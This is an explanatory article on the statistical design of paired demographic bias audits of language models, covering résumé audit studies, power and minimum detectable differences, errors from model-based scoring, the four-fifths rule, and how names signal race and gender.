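# Statistical power and design of demographic bias audits of language models

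## What a paired demographic audit measures

A demographic bias audit tests whether a language model answers people differently depending on their demographic group. The auditor writes two prompts that are identical except for a sign of the person's group, sends both to the model and compares the answers. Researchers have run such audits on topics including pay, hiring and the price of a used car. Whether an audit can find a difference of a given size depends mostly on choices the auditor makes before sending the first prompt.

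Salary advice makes a convenient example. One prompt might read:

> My name is Emily Walsh. I am an accountant with five years' experience and I have an offer from a firm in Chicago. What base salary should I ask for? Reply with a single dollar figure.

The other prompt is identical except that the name is Lakisha Washington. The two are called paired prompts. The cue is whatever signals the person's demographic group, in this case the name, and the scenario is the rest of the situation, in this case the accountant's job offer. Each answer is called a draw because models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same prompt with $92,000 one time and $90,000 the next.

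Suppose Emily's figure is $2,000 higher. The strength of the design is that qualifications cannot explain the gap, because both requests describe the same experience and the same offer. But a single pair cannot separate the effect of the name from random variation in the model's answers, since a second request for Emily might have differed from the first by just as much. Comparing the average difference over many pairs with that variation can separate them.

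### The résumé experiments

The paired design comes from tests of human decision-makers. The National Research Council's *Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination* (2004) describes decades of paired testing, in which two trained people of different races, with matched credentials, apply for the same flat or job. In one study, 38 testers bargained from a script at 153 Chicago-area car dealers. The dealers' initial offers were about $1,000 above their own cost for white men and about $1,935 above it for Black men. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that two testers always differ in accent, manner or looks, and that matching them on everything else leaves those traits to drive the result.

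In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Most advertisements received two higher-quality and two lower-quality résumés. At each quality level, the researchers randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one résumé and a distinctively white name to the other. They then counted callbacks, meaning calls or e-mails inviting the applicant to an interview. Of the 2,435 résumés with white names, 9.65% received a callback, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names. The callback rate for white names was therefore 3.20 percentage points, or about 50%, higher.

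The counts behind those percentages are small. The paper's tally by advertisement adds up to 235 callbacks for white names and 157 for African-American names, a difference of 78 among 4,870 résumés. About 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Employers favoured the white applicants for 111 advertisements and the African-American applicants for 46, and only these 157 advertisements provide information about the direction of the gap.

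Almost two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, aiming for four pairs per job, each with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. The gap was 2.05 percentage points after adjusting for region, timing and other résumé details. That is not far below the 2004 gap in percentage points, but employers contacted these applicants nearly three times as often, so the relative gap was only 9%.

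An average gap can hide differences between companies. Men and women in the same experiment had almost exactly equal contact rates, yet Kline and colleagues estimated that the gender gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so the gaps largely cancelled out in the average.

### Standard errors, power and the factor 2.80

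The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that is due to sampling. For a gap between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* independent résumés in each group, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With the 2004 callback rates and 2,435 résumés per group, the standard error of the gap is 0.78 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 1.7 to 4.7 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true gap.

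The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no true difference. The 2004 gap lies 4.1 standard errors from zero, so its p-value is about 0.00004. This calculation assumes that callbacks are independent. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the gap stayed significant when they allowed callbacks from the same employer, or for the same first name, to be correlated.

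By convention, a result is significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which means that the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. This threshold limits the risk of a false positive, a reported difference where none exists, to 5%, but it does not limit the risk of missing a real difference. Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a centre for randomised trials, notes that researchers usually plan for 80% power. At that level, they accept a one-in-five chance of missing a difference of the stated size.

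These two conventions together fix the smallest true difference that an audit has a good chance of finding. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, derived it as a multiple of the standard error. Picture the same audit run many times over. The estimates scatter in a bell curve around the true difference, and an estimate counts as significant only if it falls beyond 1.96 standard errors from zero. In any bell curve, 80% of the values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. For 80% of the estimates to clear the threshold, then, the true difference has to sit 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

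$$\text{minimum detectable difference} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.80 \times SE$$

A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would not be enough, since half the estimates would fall short of the threshold.

Bloom's own worked example gives 2.49 because he used a one-sided test with a threshold of 1.65. He had job-training schemes in mind, where only a benefit needs detecting because a useless programme and a harmful one both call for a change. Bias audits need a two-sided test because favouritism towards either group would matter and its direction is hard to predict. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) found that model advice disadvantaged names associated with Black people and women, while two earlier audits that it cites had found models favouring minorities.

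Turned around, the same formula gives a sample size. If the true callback rates were 9.65% and 6.45%, the number of résumés needed in each group for 80% power would be

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.0965 \times 0.9035 + 0.0645 \times 0.9355)}{0.032^2} \approx 1{,}130$$

The 2004 study had more than twice that, which by this calculation gave it a power of about 98%. With 500 résumés per group, the power would have been about 46%. Nobody knew the rates in 2001, and a planner allowing for a gap half as large would have needed about 4,500 résumés per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the required number.

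Audits have the least power to detect gaps in small subgroups. Among women applying for sales jobs, Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 1.54 points with a p-value of 0.35, from 502 résumés with white names and 527 with African-American ones. The standard error is about 1.65 points, so the minimum detectable difference is about 4.6 points, well above the gap in the study as a whole. The subgroup was therefore too small to show whether employers hiring for sales treated the two groups of women differently.

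The experiment by Kline and colleagues also shows how pairing improves precision. The standard error is 0.17 points for the race gap and 0.30 for the gender gap, although both estimates use the same applications and both standard errors account for correlation between applications to the same job. The corresponding detectable differences are about 0.5 and 0.8 points. Each pair sent one Black and one white name to the same job, so the job's popularity did not affect the race comparison. The researchers did not balance sex in this way, and a job could receive anywhere from zero to eight female applicants. Matching the precision of the race estimate without pairing would take roughly three times as many applications.

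### Auditing a model instead of an employer

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore had to send each employer different résumés, in different fonts and layouts, and rely on random assignment to balance the contents over many advertisements. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. Delays can cause another problem in housing tests, where somebody else may rent the flat between the two visits.

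When an auditor calls a language model through a programming interface, each request starts a fresh conversation, so the model has no memory of Emily's prompt when it receives Lakisha's. The auditor can therefore send exactly the same text under both names, a comparison that is never possible with an employer, and can send each version a hundred times to average out the randomness in the model's responses.

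Prompts also cost very little. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, put 395,200 salary questions to four versions of ChatGPT in about a day, for $107.60. The weekly supply of new job openings was the main limit on the 2004 experiment. A model audit has no comparable limit, so researchers can easily mistake the number of answers for the amount of evidence.

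In all 395,200 of those questions, a recent graduate was joining Google in the San Francisco Bay Area as a programme manager. The researchers varied the pronouns, the university, the degree subject and whether the employee or the hiring manager was asking. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) describes two salary-advice experiments, the first of which gathered 6,000 answers across three occupations at two ages, or about 500 answers for each gender in each of six situations. Salinas and colleagues used a wider range of prompts, combining 42 templates with 40 names and repeating every combination 100 times.

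| Study | Answers or applications | Situations they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 4,870 | 1,323 job advertisements |
| Kline and colleagues | 83,643 | 11,114 jobs at 108 firms |
| Salinas and colleagues | 168,000 | 14 situations, each at three levels of detail |
| Geiger and colleagues | 395,200 | 1 job, asked about from two sides |
| Born and colleagues, first experiment | 6,000 | 3 occupations at 2 ages |

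The first experiment by Born and colleagues found that the model recommended $2,408 more to men than to women, with a standard error of $159. Multiplying the standard error by 2.80 gives a minimum detectable difference of about $445. The finding seems sound for the six situations tested, since the gap favoured men in all of them. But the standard error is probably too small to support a claim about salary advice in general, because it reflects the scatter of answers within those situations and very little of how the gap might change for nurses, electricians or people aged 25.

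Field researchers face the same difficulty when they study villages and schools, because people in the same village or school resemble one another. According to J-PAL, the effective sample size would be the number of clusters if everyone in a cluster responded identically, and the number of people if those in a cluster were no more alike than strangers. In an audit, repeated draws from one prompt form a cluster. The independent units, which are sampled from a wider population, are usually the scenarios and names.

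The résumé experiments sampled employers, so their averages describe a labour market. An audit of one model samples the situations given to that model, so its results may not carry over to another model or even to the next version. Born and colleagues' second experiment gave four models the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended $15,915 more to men than to women, while the gap for Llama 3.3 70B was $1,594. Geiger and colleagues found larger differences between versions of ChatGPT, and between the employee's and the employer's wording, than between genders.

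### The effect of a cue on an answer

A paired audit estimates the average effect of a cue on the model's answers across the scenarios the auditor chose. Salinas and colleagues say that their design identifies the effect of names on output, not of race. A name may also suggest social class or age, and many Black Americans do not have a distinctively Black name.

A paired audit does not measure harm to real users. A lower salary figure costs Lakisha money only if she mentions her name, uses the advice in the negotiation, and ends up with less than she would have otherwise. The résumé studies have a similar limit, since Bertrand and Mullainathan could not convert missing callbacks into missing jobs or wages. Born and colleagues measured the advice, not what people do with it. They cite decades of research in which expectations formed before a negotiation affected its outcome, so the advice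 could plausibly affect pay, but the size of that effect is unknown.

The choice of scenarios can also make an audit's estimate differ from everyday experience. Heckman and Siegelman argued that discrimination at a randomly chosen firm differs from what the average applicant encounters, because applicants do not choose firms at random. The National Research Council reported the reply that people who expect discrimination change where they apply, so the average of their actual experiences would understate how much discrimination there is to avoid. For a language model, the equivalent question is which requests people send and how often they reveal who they are. An auditor has to sample scenarios and cues in those proportions to estimate the average gap across real conversations, but can choose them freely to test whether a name can change the answer at all.

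## Choosing the outcome and the smallest difference that matters

Before writing any prompts, an auditor has to decide what to record from each answer and how large a gap would be worth acting on. Both choices affect how many answers the audit needs. An auditor who made them after seeing the results could too easily pick an outcome that shows a gap, or a threshold that the gap doesn't reach.

### Yes or no, an amount, a rating or free text

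A yes-or-no outcome suits a model that screens loan applications or tells patients whether to go to hospital. The result is easy to interpret, since a gap of 3 percentage points means that 3 more people in every 100 receive the better answer in one group than in the other. But each answer carries little information. If the figures in an audit of salary advice follow a bell curve, recording only whether each one is above or below the median requires about 57% more answers to detect a given gap than recording the dollar amounts. With a cut-off that only 2% of the figures exceed, the audit needs about eight times as many answers as one that records the dollar amounts.

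Some providers return the probability that the model assigned to "yes", which recovers much of the lost information. If that probability is 62% for one name and 60% for the other, an auditor can measure the gap with a single request for each prompt. An auditor who can only count answers would need about 9,300 draws of each prompt to detect it with 80% power. This works less well for models that reason before answering, because the probability of "yes" then depends on reasoning that varies from draw to draw.

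Amounts, such as salaries, prices and loan sums, are more precise and come in units that people care about, but using them makes an audit somewhat less realistic. Someone who asks a chatbot about pay usually gets a range and several paragraphs of advice, and an instruction to reply with a single dollar figure removes both.

A rating from 1 to 10 looks like an amount but has no natural unit. Models also tend to use only a few of the available values, so many pairs tie. A gap of 0.2 points matters if employers interview everyone rated 8 or above and many applicants sit near that line, and it may not matter at all otherwise. An auditor who records ratings should therefore find out what decision they feed into. (Ranking several applicants against one another is a different task, with its own problems of answer format.)

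Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) compared several outcomes in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*. They first told four models to answer exam questions as a given persona, such as a woman or a migrant, and compared accuracy in 18 subjects. Only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, and 2 after a correction for the number of tests. In the second experiment, users stated their sex and their answer to an exam question, and the model said whether the answer was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the model accepted women's answers more often, even when they were wrong. In the third, the researchers asked the models for an opening salary request, and 111 of 400 comparisons between groups were significant.

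Sorokovikova and colleagues concluded that pay is a more revealing measure of bias than exam scores. That may be right, but the experiments also differed in power. Each exam comparison used 100 questions, asked once. If changing the persona altered the result on ten questions, nine of those changes would have had to go in the same direction to reach significance in an exact test, a gap of 8 percentage points in accuracy. The salary experiment collected 30 answers to each prompt. The researchers also suggest using the share of significant comparisons as a measure of bias. That share would rise with more answers per prompt even if the dollar gaps stayed the same, so the average gap in dollars is a better measure.

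The second experiment raises another problem, because agreeing with a wrong answer does not help the user. An auditor needs to decide in advance which answer leaves the user better off. For a salary request, a higher figure is usually better unless it is high enough to put an employer off.

### Scoring free text with a second model

Most chatbot users receive free text, which auditors have to convert into numbers. Human readers are slow and expensive, so large audits use a second model to score the text. The most extensive example is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently depending on their names. The researchers call this first-person fairness, as distinct from fairness towards the people a model is asked to judge. They focused on it because people use chatbots more to write their own résumés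 than to screen other people's. ChatGPT can store a user's name from earlier conversations, and at the time it had the name in about 15% of chats.

The researchers took the first message from real chats and generated new answers to it under different stored names. They collected 1.1 million prompts and tested six models. They sorted most of the prompts into 66 tasks, such as creating a résumé or writing a story. These tasks covered only about 30% of real use, so they also kept a random sample of all chats. For each prompt, they drew two names at random from each group, which gave four comparisons between any two groups.

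One public prompt asked for 5 simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about 5% of the time when the user was named Anthony and about half the time when the user was named Ashley. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". An audit that used only one of these wordings would have confidently reached a conclusion that results from the other wording contradict.

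GPT-4o scored each prompt and its two answers by choosing one of three options: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would be. If both names received each kind of project half the time, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype by chance and another quarter would reverse it. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped pairs, which gives zero when the name has no effect.

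The scorer was not told which answer had gone to which group. In an earlier version that included this information, GPT-4o labelled nearly any difference as harmful, and it often contradicted itself by giving the same verdict after the groups were swapped.

On random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. Open-ended tasks produced higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on stories, while every other model averaged below 1% on every task. The quality of the answers, including their accuracy and clarity, did not differ significantly by gender or race. The measure responded as expected to reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher in versions of the models that had not yet gone through it.

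The researchers checked GPT-4o's scores against the average rating paid volunteers gave to a sample of answer pairs, 50 of them for gender.

| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

Agreement on direction matters less than the correlation, because many pairs had ratings close to zero, where the sign is nearly arbitrary. Even so, the scorer was much less reliable for some groups than for others. Eloundou and colleagues report lower rates of harmful stereotyping by race than by gender in most domains. For Hispanic names, a low rate could mean that ChatGPT's answers were fair or that GPT-4o failed to detect what people would object to. The correlation of 0.34 is uncertain, because with about 50 pairs the 95% interval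 runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.6. Other scorers did not agree with people much better overall, but Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison.

Scorers can differ enough to change a result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice of scorer accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score on a safety benchmark. In that study's safety and political-ideology tests, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. More prompts do not solve this problem, because a scorer that gives lower scores to a writing style the audited model uses more often with one group will keep doing so however many answers it scores.

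Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the same effect in benchmarks that rank models. When a single scorer graded answers one at a time, reliability levelled off no matter how many questions the benchmark contained. Asking the scorer to choose between two answers nearly removed this limit, but the scorer then favoured whichever answer it saw first by 8.6 percentage points. OpenAI's researchers dealt with this by scoring every pair in both orders and averaging the results. A bias audit can do the same, and can repeat the scoring with two or three models from different developers to check whether the gap remains.

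### What scoring errors do to a gap

The effect of a scorer's mistakes is simple to calculate when the outcome is yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves alone. If a proportion *p* of the answers are harmful, the audit reports

$$\text{reported rate} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

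The first term counts the real harms that the scorer catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Writing this out for two groups and subtracting gives

$$\text{reported difference} = (p_1 - p_2) \times (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)$$

The scorer's errors shrink the true difference by a fixed factor. A scorer with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity preserves 89% of the difference, and one with 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity preserves 50%. A scorer that labels responses at random preserves none of it.

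Even with a factor of 0.89, the reported rates can be badly wrong when the harm is rare. Suppose an audit collects 100,000 answers, of which 0.1% are harmful. The scorer catches 90 of the 100 harmful answers, but it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 999. The reported rate is then about 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flagged answers are false alarms.

If a second group suffers the harm twice as often, at 0.2%, its reported rate is about 1.2%, only 8% higher than the first group's. The false alarms also add noise, so the audit would need about nine times as many answers as it would with a perfect scorer.

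These formulas assume that the scorer makes mistakes equally often for both groups. If the false-alarm rate were 1.0% for answers to one group and 1.2% for answers to the other, the audit would report a gap of about 0.2 percentage points where none existed, which is twice the rate of the harm. Hiding the groups from the scorer reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the answers may contain the user's name or other clues. Eloundou and colleagues filtered out prompts and answers that implied gender or race.

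The study's net measure subtracts one direction from the other, so false alarms that are equally common in both directions cancel on average. This is how the study could report rates below 0.1% with an imperfect scorer. But the cancelled errors still add noise, and missed stereotypes still shrink the estimate.

An auditor can estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of answers from each group, then divide the reported difference by the factor. For rare harms, the auditor needs a very accurate estimate of specificity, which takes a large sample. If people checked 50 harmless answers and found no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%. The human comparison in the OpenAI study is too small to provide estimates that accurate. The researchers also chose its 50 gender pairs to cover the whole range of scores, which probably makes the agreement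 look better than it would be among ordinary chats, where nearly every pair is harmless.

### How large a difference is worth acting on

Statistical significance does not show whether a difference is large enough to matter. Eloundou and colleagues had so many prompts that style differences of less than 1% could be significant, including some that human readers would probably not notice. Auditors have to choose a threshold based on the consequences of a difference, and fix it before the audit. This threshold, the smallest difference that matters, is the size below which no one would act.

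Gaps in human decisions can help auditors set the threshold. An auditor of a hiring tool could start from the 2-point gap in contact rates that Kline and colleagues found at large American employers. A tool with the same gap would be no fairer than the recruiters it replaced, so 2 points is better treated as an upper limit on the threshold. For salary advice, Eloundou and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found recommended salaries differed by up to 5% between groups, or $6,000 on a salary of $120,000.

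Working out what a gap would cost one person is usually more informative. Someone whose starting salary is $1,200 lower loses about $13,800 over ten years if pay rises by 3% a year. A $1,200 gap in the salary a model advises people to request has a smaller effect, because employers do not grant every request in full. If they concede half of each extra dollar requested, the loss is about $6,900.

The same reasoning applies to health, although the consequences are harder to value in money. Suppose 5% of the people who describe certain symptoms are having a heart attack. If the model tells one group to call an ambulance 1 percentage point less often than another, then for every 2,000 people in that group who describe the symptoms, one extra person having a heart attack would not get that advice. Most auditors would want to detect a gap that small, and perhaps a smaller one. A 1-point gap in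 how often the model recommends a particular brand of plaster would not justify the expense of detecting it.

Harm can also add up across users. Eloundou and colleagues point out that subtle biases could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate even if no single user notices them. If a name is available in 15% of chats and 0.1% of those contain a harmful stereotype, a million chats would include about 150 with one. But auditors cannot set a threshold from the total alone, because any gap adds up to a large number with enough users. A difference of $12 in advice to 100,000 people comes to $1.2 million. The total is more useful for comparing products, since a widely used chatbot justifies a larger audit and a stricter threshold than a tool with 500 users, even if the harm per person is the same.

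### The four-fifths rule and New York City's audits

The best-known numerical threshold comes from American employment law. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to.

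The results of the 2004 résumé experiment fail this rule, because the callback rate for African-American names was 67% of the rate for white names. The results of the larger experiment by Kline and colleagues pass, with a ratio of 92%, even though the gap was about 12 standard errors from zero. The rule is a rough screen for large disparities and was never meant to find every difference in treatment.

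The four-fifths rule also gives strange results outside hiring. Applied to salary advice, it would accept a model that recommends $96,000 for one group and $120,000 for the other. When an outcome is common, the result depends on whether the auditor compares how often it occurs or how often it doesn't. If a model approves 98% of one group's loans and 96% of another's, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, but the second group is refused twice as often.

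In small samples the ratio is mostly noise. Suppose a tool selects 30% of each of two groups in the long run. With 50 independent applicants in each group, the observed ratio of the lower rate to the higher will fall below four-fifths about 46% of the time. With 500 in each group, that happens about 2% of the time. The rule can also miss a real disparity. If the true rates are 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.70, samples of 50 per group will pass about a third of the time. The guidelines let agencies discount disparities that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant, but people who quote the rule often omit that part.

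New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses the same ratio. It requires employers who rely on automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of them. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median, which loses some of the scores' precision. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require a confidence interval or a minimum sample size.

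Auditors in New York may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the remaining groups can still be small. Among 2,500 applicants, a group at the 2% limit has 50 members. If the tool selects 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the group's selection rate runs from about 17% to 43%.

The federal rule has recently lost much of its official support. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It objected that they allow liability for unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).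 The EEOC enforces Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Title VII has not changed, and Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that private plaintiffs can still sue over unequal results.

The EEOC has proposed withdrawing the guidelines and sent the proposal to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and would not bind other agencies. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, the law firm NT Lakis reports. New York's law is a city ordinance with its own definitions, so it does not depend on the guidelines.

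The dispute matters less for paired audits. The four-fifths rule compares real applicants, whose qualifications may differ, and the argument is about whether unequal results alone should create liability. A paired audit holds qualifications constant, so it comes closer to testing whether a person would have received a different answer but for their apparent race or sex. The Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VII as prohibiting that kind of unequal treatment and accepts statistics as one form of evidence for it. A court might still not attribute intent to a company because of its model's behaviour. A chatbot that advises a job seeker is also not making an employment decision, so legal thresholds are at most an analogy for salary advice.

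### The case against any threshold

Many people would reject the idea of a smallest difference that matters. Sorokovikova and colleagues open their paper by stating that people cannot be treated differently because of their sex, race, religion or similar characteristics, and they make no exception for small differences. The Office of Legal Counsel, arguing for a very different policy, also starts from a right to equal treatment rather than equal outcomes. On this view, a shop that charged Black customers one cent more would wrong them, and the size of the surcharge would affect only how much compensation the shop owed.

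This is a strong argument about what is acceptable, but it doesn't determine how many prompts an auditor should send, because no finite sample can show that a difference is exactly zero. Swapping Emily for Anne, a name with similar associations, will also change a model's probabilities slightly, so every model that takes the name as input would fail a test that required identical behaviour. The argument is against differences caused by race or sex, and to isolate those, the auditor has to compare the gap between groups with the gaps between names within each group.

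Sometimes a person's group is relevant information. A patient's sex can affect the likely cause of a symptom, for example. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge a case for some personalisation, but they also note that a name is an unreliable guide to who somebody is. An auditor who rejects all thresholds still has to say which differences count as caused by race alone and which reflect a relevant fact.

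An auditor who holds this view should spend the whole budget on precision, instead of stopping once the audit can detect some chosen gap. The auditor should report the estimate and its confidence interval even when the gap is tiny, and should never describe a non-significant result as an absence of bias. The auditor should also look at scenarios separately, since opposite gaps can cancel out in the average. Where the name serves no purpose, the developer can remove it before the prompt reaches the model. This guarantees that the name has no effect, which no audit can do. Dialect or other details may still reveal the person's group.

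A threshold is compatible with all of this if the auditor uses it only to plan the sample. It then sets the size of the gap that the audit must be able to detect, and implies nothing about whether smaller gaps are acceptable. A conflict arises if the auditor later uses the same figure as an equivalence margin to declare a model's remaining difference small enough.

### A threshold of $1,200 for the salary audit

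For jobs in the salary audit where the model typically recommends about $120,000, an auditor could set the smallest difference that matters at $1,200, or 1%. Others could defend $600 or $2,400. The $1,200 threshold is about half the $2,408 gap that Born and colleagues found in their first experiment, and a fifth of the largest variation in the earlier audit that OpenAI's researchers cite. Most employees would also notice a difference of that size in their pay. For jobs with other salaries, the auditor can keep the threshold at 1% and analyse percentage differences, so that a gap in surgeons' pay does not obscure one in cleaners' pay.

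The $1,200 is an average over many pairs, and few individual pairs will differ by that amount. A model that rounds its advice to the nearest $5,000 could produce this average by giving the same figure for both names in 76% of pairs and $5,000 more for one group's name in the other 24%. Reading a handful of answers would probably not reveal this pattern.

To detect a true gap of $1,200 with 80% power, the audit needs a standard error of at most $1,200 / 2.80, or about $429. This standard error must account for variation between scenarios and names.

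## Choosing names that signal race and gender

The two names in the salary example differ in more than the race they suggest. To many Americans, Emily and Lakisha also suggest different family backgrounds. Emily is the more common name, and a language model may split the two into different numbers of tokens. Any of these differences could change the recommended salary, so an auditor needs to know how else the names differ before attributing a $1,200 gap to race.

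### Where name lists come from

Researchers have traditionally taken names from birth records. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used New York State births from 1994 to 2012, which show the race and education of the mothers who chose each name. But birth records leave out immigrants, and many states share them only with health authorities.

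Other lists come from adults who stated their own race on a form. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) lists 4,250 first names from mortgage applications. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) covers 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames from the voter files of six Southern states. Neither population matches the country's racial makeup. The mortgage applicants were 82.3% White and 4.2% Black, while the voters were 62.8% White and 21.8% Black.

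The racial mix of the data source affects which names pass a cut-off. Suppose a name is ten times as common among Black people as among White people. Leaving other groups aside, about 34% of the people with that name would be Black in the mortgage data, and about 78% in the voter files. An auditor who required a 75% share would therefore accept the name only when using the voter files. Comparing how common the name is within each group avoids this problem. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* instead reweights each group to its share of the census, which also works.

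The longest lists also include names with very little data. Rosenman and colleagues combined seven voter files per state and kept every name that appeared at least 25 times. Since a person who stayed registered throughout appears seven times, the racial breakdown of some names may come from only four people. About 43% of the first names appear fewer than 50 times.

These records show who has a name, but readers react to the person they imagine when they see it. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) therefore reports ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names, and of 26 other characteristics for 336 of them. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023), 4,026 people answered questions about the race, education, income and citizenship that 600 full names suggested.

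It is not clear how much the choice of list matters in a model audit. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) took 50 names for each combination of race and gender from each of three lists: the mortgage list, the voter list, and the ratings by Elder and Hayes. It measured how each set of names shifted three models' answers compared with prompts that had no name. The shifts had a correlation of about 0.99 across lists, although few names overlapped. But the shifts for Black and White names also had a correlation of about 0.99, so the agreement across lists mostly reflects the effect of adding any name to a prompt. The lists could still produce different racial gaps.

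### How reliably people recognise race from a name

Gaddis asked 7,881 Americans to type the race or ethnicity they associated with each of 20 first names, some shown with a surname. Respondents could also answer "none". The table shows how often they gave the intended race for 80 Black and 80 White first names.

| First names | No surname | White surname | Black surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 75.0% | 66.5% | 82.5% |
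| White | 87.3% | 92.4% | 67.9% |

Some names signalled race much better than others. When paired with a Black surname, DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal were each recognised as Black by over 95% of respondents, but Bria, Sade and Jasmine by fewer than 65%. A quarter of the Black names had recognition rates below 75%. Of the 89 name-based audits that Gaddis found, fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names.

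Poor recognition shrinks the measured gap, just as a scorer's errors do. If readers treat everyone they fail to recognise as Black as if they were White, a name that 60% of readers recognise will show only 60% of the true gap. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 2.8 times as many answers. Respondents also recognised 77.3% of men's Black names but only 71.9% of women's, so an audit could find a smaller racial gap among women simply because their names were weaker cues. (Models may recognise names more or less often than people do.)

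Adding a surname is the simplest way to strengthen the cue. The salary example already does this, since about 96% of Americans called Walsh are White and 90% of those called Washington are Black. But Washington is unusual, as only nine of the 1,000 most common surnames are majority Black. Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024), in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, ranked surnames by how common they are among Black Americans, and the top three were Williams, Johnson and Smith. According to census figures, 48%, 35% and 23% of people with those surnames are Black. Crabtree and Chykina (2018), in *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies*, showed that the racial make-up of the area also matters, so the surname Williams may suggest different races in different cities.

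A surname is a weak cue on its own. Gaddis describes three résumé audits of similar questions, run at about the same time in many of the same cities. One signalled race by pairing Black surnames with generic or White first names and found no discrimination. The other two used different names and reached different conclusions. The studies differed in other ways too, so the names are only one possible explanation.

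### Social class, age and nationality

Some of the names that people most readily recognise as Black also suggest a lower social class. Gaddis found that respondents recognised 91.8% of Black names from the quarter with the least-educated mothers as Black, but only 59.5% from the quarter with the most-educated mothers. For example, about 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92% of those named Jabari, but 12.8% of DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 56.8% of Jabaris'.

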